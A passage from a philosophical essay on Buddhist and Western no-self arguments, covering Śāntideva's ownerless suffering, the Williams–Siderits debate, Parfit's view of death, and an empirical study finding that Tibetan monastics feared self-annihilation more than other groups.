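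Zahavi can accept all the losses except the last, the loss of for-me-ness. Henriksen and Parnas (2019), in *Experiences without For-me-ness?*, examine cases from mental illness and psychedelics that other philosophers offer as examples of this loss. All such cases are hard to interpret because "I had no self" could mean that someone lost her personality, her sense of where her body ends or her sense of being in control. We can conclude that she lost for-me-ness only if she lost something that remains when all of these are gone, and people have no ordinary word for that.

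### From a selfless experience to no self

Suppose some people do lose every sense of self. It may seem to follow that there is no self:

1. During the episode, Maria experiences no self.
2. If there were a self, she would experience it then.
3. So there is no self.

The second premise is false of most kinds of self. A soul could exist without Maria noticing it, and her living body continues whether or not she feels it is hers. An Advaitin would say that she does experience her true self during the episode, more clearly than ever, and that only her ego disappeared.

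The premise is true of a self that consists in experiencing oneself, which is how Schmidt interprets Zahavi's account of the self. If Maria lost for-me-ness for ten minutes, she had no minimal self during that time. But this does not show that she lacks one the rest of the time, any more than a pause in a dance shows that the dance was an illusion before it stopped.

Albahari argues more carefully that if the feeling of being an owner can disappear while awareness continues, some mechanism probably produces the feeling, and scientists may be able to describe that mechanism without mentioning a self. An owner behind the feeling would then be unnecessary. This is a reasonable argument against a soul-like self, though most of its force comes from the simpler explanation and not from the loss of the feeling. Trees exist even though people can lose their sight and scientists can explain how the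 eyes and brain produce images of trees. But we have other evidence for trees, so anyone who believes in a separate owner needs other evidence too.

Selfless experiences may be more useful for changing people than for proving anything. Albahari (2014), in *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism*, imagines a philosopher called Mary Analogue who knows every theoretical reason for denying the self. When she lectures on the subject, stage fright makes her stumble over her words, because she still feels that there is a self whom the audience might humiliate. If she lost that feeling, her emotions would match what she already knew, just as they would if she knew that feathers were harmless and overcame a fear of them. Albahari *assumes* that there is no self in order to describe this improvement. If Mary's theory were false, losing the feeling would make her calmer but also more deeply mistaken.

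Suppose Maria comes back from a retreat and says, "I had an experience in which there was no me." If nothing in the experience marked it as hers, it is also unclear how she can remember it as her own. A defender of Zahavi can say that the experience must have had for-me-ness, and that Maria lost only her more elaborate sense of who she is.

This reply assumes that someone can remember an experience as hers only if it had a mark of ownership. Maria might find a picture of an empty beach on her phone and, although she isn't in it, know that she took it because of how it got there. Her brain may similarly have stored a selfless experience and later presented it as part of her past, adding the "I" when she remembered it. The memory is hers because the experience occurred in the same living body and left its trace there.

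But if memory can add an "I" to an experience, it can also leave out one that was there. Maria may have had a faint sense of herself during the retreat that she no longer remembers, or that her teacher's description has led her to overlook. She could report the experience while it was happening, but paying attention to it and choosing her words might bring back the sense of being an agent. An experimenter could instead look for a brain signal that reliably disappears with for-me-ness, but he would first need some cases in which he knew that for-me-ness had disappeared. At present, he could identify them only by trusting reports like Maria's.

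## What follows for death, selfishness and concern for others

Many Buddhists say that giving up belief in a self makes people less afraid of death and kinder to others. These conclusions don't all require denying the same kind of self.

Some conclusions about death, selfishness and concern for others require only the denial of a soul-like self. For example, if Maria denies that she has such a self, she has to give up any hope that her soul will carry her into another life, but she can still believe that she is a living process with a past and a future.

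Other conclusions require much more than denying the soul. Suppose someone tells Maria that her toothache is no more hers than her brother's, or that nobody will lose anything when she dies. Even without a soul, she could be a process that has the toothache and can end too soon. To reach either conclusion, she would also have to deny that this process is a subject who can own a pain or lose a future, whether we call that subject a self or a person.

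### Śāntideva's ownerless suffering

The best-known argument of this stronger kind is in Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, which Kate Crosby and Andrew Skilton translated in 1995. The text is a guide for the *bodhisattva*, a person who seeks to become a buddha for the benefit of all living beings.

Śāntideva first appeals to fairness. Other people dislike fear and suffering as much as he does, so he asks what is so special about him that he should protect only himself. An egoist might answer that other people's pain doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the egoist's future pain doesn't hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. Likewise, a pain in the foot is not in the hand, but the hand still helps the foot.

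The egoist can say that the future pain will be *his*, and that the hand and the foot are both his. Śāntideva then tries to show that no pain is anyone's:

1. A series, such as a queue, and a collection, such as an army, are not real.
2. A person is only a series of moments of consciousness and a collection of constituents.
3. So nobody exists to whom suffering could belong.
4. If suffering has no owner, the only reason to prevent it is that it is suffering.
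5. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
6. So we should prevent all of it, not just what we call our own.

The third step doesn't follow from the absence of a soul. If Maria is a living process, her hand pulls a thorn out of her foot because both belong to the same animal, which feels the pain. Her brother's foot doesn't belong to that animal. Śāntideva therefore needs the first step, the same assumption about wholes that Vasubandhu used against the Personalists.

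Śāntideva may not have written the verses on ownerless suffering. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses appear to be later additions by an anonymous editor, and warn against assuming that the text is consistent.

### Williams's objection and the replies

The British scholar Paul Williams argued that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva path. His objection is a dilemma about whether persons exist even conventionally.

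If persons exist conventionally, Maria can tell herself apart from her brother, which is all she needs to be selfish. As Williams says, "I can still put myself first." If persons don't exist even conventionally, she can't help anyone, because she can't tell the person who is suffering from the person who is fine, and there would be nobody to do the helping. Williams also thinks a pain without a subject makes no sense, because being in pain is something that happens to someone.

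Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, replies that persons do exist conventionally, and asks what the convention is for. Children have to learn it. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not yet care about tomorrow's unhappy child. Learning to care prevents a lot of pain, because people who identify with their future selves avoid small pleasures that would cause them great suffering later. Siderits thinks this is why it makes sense to think in terms of persons. But if the purpose is to reduce suffering, people would reduce more of it by also identifying with others.

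This is a good answer to the second half of the dilemma. A bodhisattva can tell people apart without favoring herself, just as a nurse can tell her patients apart without having a favorite.

It is a weaker answer to the first half, because an egoist can deny that the convention exists to reduce *everyone's* suffering. In *Reply to Paul Williams* (2000), Siderits himself suggests that some early human groups taught their young to care about their own futures, and that those groups became our ancestors. That would explain the habit by its benefits to those who had it and their descendants, without showing that it has an impartial purpose.

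Siderits also concedes that the argument fails if it is ultimately true that pains must have subjects. He thinks they need not, partly because some meditators report pains without a subject. A process theorist can reply that such pains still occur in the life of a particular organism, even if they don't seem to belong to anyone.

In *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (2011), Stephen Harris agrees with Siderits that Śāntideva accepts conventional persons, but thinks the argument still fails. If Maria's conventional identity with her future self gives her a reason to care about that self, it also gives her a reason to put that self first. If the identity is too much of a fiction to give her such a reason, she may conclude that she need not care about *anyone's* future, including her own. Śāntideva says everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. Harris replies that people may agree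 only because they believe they and those they love will still exist.

Harris discusses a more promising version by Barbra Clayton, who compares Śāntideva's reasoning to an argument against discrimination. Anyone who gives one person's welfare priority has to point to a relevant difference, and if there is no lasting self, "that one will be me" may no longer be enough. But a process theorist can point to other differences. Maria's future self, unlike her brother's, will remember her life and have to live with her decisions. Whether these differences justify her favoring herself is a moral question that the absence of a soul doesn't settle.

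Others have tried to change the idea of a person instead. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, objects that Williams considers only individualistic conceptions of a person. Harris takes the alternative to be a self that includes other people. He doubts that the disputed verses mean this, since according to them suffering has no owner, and a self that included other people would still be an owner.

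I think Harris is right that the argument fails. It depends mainly on the premise that suffering is bad no matter whose it is, which someone who believes in souls can also accept. Śāntideva's opening question, "What is so special about me?", is also more persuasive than his metaphysics. Harris suggests that the verses may be meditation exercises, meant to change how people feel. Śāntideva does say that people came to think of their bodies as "I" through habit, and that with practice they could come to think of others the same way.

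### Does belief in a self make people selfish?

Garfield makes the reverse claim, that belief in a self leads to moral egoism. According to Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015), in *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, people who take themselves to be selves treat "I" and "mine" as specially important. They then divide the world into "me, et al." and come to think that it is rational to put themselves first. But everyone else could divide the world in the same way with equal justification, so the division doesn't justify anyone's selfishness.

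In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson calls the step from belief in a self to egoism "a huge non sequitur". Plato, Augustine, Kant, the Hindu philosopher Rāmānuja and Simone Weil all believed in the kind of self that Garfield rejects, and all condemned egoism. Thompson adds that some of the strongest arguments against egoism come from philosophers who think all selves have equal dignity.

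Thompson is right that belief in a self doesn't *entail* egoism. If Maria thinks she has a soul, she will normally think her brother has one too, and nothing about having a soul makes hers more important. Garfield's own remark about "me, et al." supports this, since a believer in souls could use it as an argument against egoism.

Garfield could retreat to the psychological claim that feeling like a separate owner tends to make people selfish, even if it gives them no good reason to be. Thompson's list of philosophers doesn't refute this claim, because people can condemn a fault they have themselves. But Garfield would need evidence about how people behave to support it.

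### Parfit's glass tunnel

Parfit, who thought a person's existence consists in connected physical and mental events, said that this view made him less afraid of death. Dominic Wilkinson (2023) quotes his description in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*. While Parfit believed that personal identity was what mattered, his life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. He felt closer to other people and cared less about the rest of his own life, and his death seemed to him "less bad."

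He supported this by redescribing his death as only the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his brain or to his present experiences. This description requires him to deny only that there is a soul-like self, or some other further fact that makes a future person *him*.

The redescription of death may be correct without being comforting. Suppose Maria's husband tells her that their divorce means only that two people will stop living together and making plans. He may be right, but living together and making plans were what she cared about. Wilkinson reports a similar objection by Patrick Hummel, who doubts that redescribing death can make it less bad.

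Thomas Nagel argues that death is bad because it deprives us of the good things in life. A dog that dies young loses years of walks and dinners, and we can regret this without thinking the dog had a soul. So a self that is a process can also lose a lot by dying.

Parfit's view that what matters in survival comes in degrees is a better reason to mind death less. Maria may have little in common with the woman she would be in forty years, so she may have less reason to mind losing that woman's experiences. But as Wilkinson points out, this is little comfort to someone who may die tomorrow, because she is closely connected to the person who would have enjoyed next week. Parfit's view could even make things worse if Maria comes to think that she will "die" several times as one self replaces another.

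Some of Parfit's consolation comes from his view of time, not his view of the self. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates lost her husband, Parfit wrote to her that the dead are no less real for not existing now, just as people in New Zealand are no less real for not being here. Someone who believed in souls could find this just as comforting or, like many grieving people, not comforting at all.

Wilkinson distinguishes showing that it is rational to care less about death from making people care less. Parfit's report is some evidence that his view made him care less. But it is one man's account of his own feelings, and he also admitted to thinking about death in the old way after he had changed his mind.

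### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

According to *On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death* (2025), Buddhists trace the fear of death to attachment to a permanent, controlling self. This view led Nichols, Strohminger, Garfield and colleagues, in *Death and the Self* (2018), to expect Buddhists, especially monastics, to fear death less than other people do.

They compared Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer some of the questions.

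Participants first rated how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years, with 100 meaning "exactly the same". They also said how much they agreed that they had a core self that never changes, and whether they reassured themselves about death by thinking that no self stays the same.

The researchers then measured fear of "self-annihilation" with four statements about dying a year from now, including one about being frightened by the destruction of the self. In a separate task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and that the only dose of a medicine could either give them six more months or go to a stranger with the same disease. They chose who should get it as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

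| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Uses no-self to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | No data |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | No data |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
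| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | No data | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | No data |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than anyone else, and every one of them rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero. Yet they were the most afraid of self-annihilation and the least willing to give up the medicine. Their overall scores for fear of death, however, were about the same as those of every other group except the Hindus.

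This counts against the idea that learning the no-self doctrine is enough to make people calm and generous. The doctrine could still be true, and it could still give people good reason to fear death less.

### Why were the monastics more afraid?

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still feel like the same person throughout life, despite what they say. When people remember a first kiss and imagine next summer, they feel that the same person is in both. The researchers mention the Tibetan yogi Milarepa, who wrote of being overcome with grief when he found his mother's bones. They connect this with the traditional distinction between learned and inborn views of the self, of which argument can remove only the learned one.

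An inborn view would explain why the monastics feared death as much as other people did, but not why they feared it more. The researchers therefore add that the doctrine may have destroyed the monastics' belief that they will survive into another life, but not their feeling of being someone in this one. Death would then be the end of the only self they really believe in.

I am not convinced by this addition. The monastics believed in life after death no less than the other religious groups did, although they may not have thought that the person reborn would be *them*. Many nonreligious Americans presumably also think death ends the only self they have, but their average fear score was only 3.33.

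A second explanation is that the monastics had not meditated enough. None of the participants were long-term meditators, and Panaïoti notes that Buddhists have always said that rejecting the self in theory is not enough without meditation and ethical training. But this too explains only why the doctrine didn't help. Garfield and colleagues conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all", but that only describes the result.

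The problem may instead lie in the measures. Two-thirds of the Hindus said they took comfort in having no lasting self, although as a group they believed in a core self almost as strongly as the Americans did. Some of them probably didn't take the statement literally.

The fear scale was also confusing, because 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the answers afterwards. If the monastics had read it backwards, their real score would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. This is unlikely, though, because lay Tibetans answered in the same language without such a result, and the medicine task gave a result in the same direction as the fear scale.

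The medicine task also has problems. A monk may keep the dose because he thinks he can do more good for others than a random stranger, or he may be more honest about what he would do. The researchers mention both possibilities, but see no good reason to think that the other groups were less honest.

The monastics also differ from the other groups in many ways besides their beliefs about the self. Wilkinson suggests, for example, that regularly meditating on death may make monastics more anxious about it. The researchers sampled two monasteries far apart, so the result is probably not peculiar to one of them, but both belong to the Tibetan tradition. Wilkinson called for replication in other groups, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

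Garfield and colleagues still see some support for Śāntideva in the results, because fear of self-annihilation and selfishness went together. This is weak evidence, because the other groups that did the medicine task hardly differed from one another, so the pattern depends almost entirely on the monastics.

More recent studies bear on whether meditation would have helped. Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, used brain recordings to study how meditators respond to death. According to BIAL Foundation's *Meditation and the way we face death*, experienced meditators seemed to accept the idea of their own death, whereas novices tended to reject it. But *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (2025) found no correlation between this kind of brain measure and people's fear of death. A person's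 brain may therefore show less "denial" without her fearing death any less.

*Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) tested brief mindfulness exercises in a randomized trial, which *Embracing change* (2025) cites as evidence that such training reduces the fear of death. But mindfulness can calm people without changing what they think or feel about the self. A better test would be to decide what result would count against the Buddhist prediction, then put the 2018 questions to monastics who have meditated for decades. Without that decision, any remaining fear could be explained as a sign of too little meditation.
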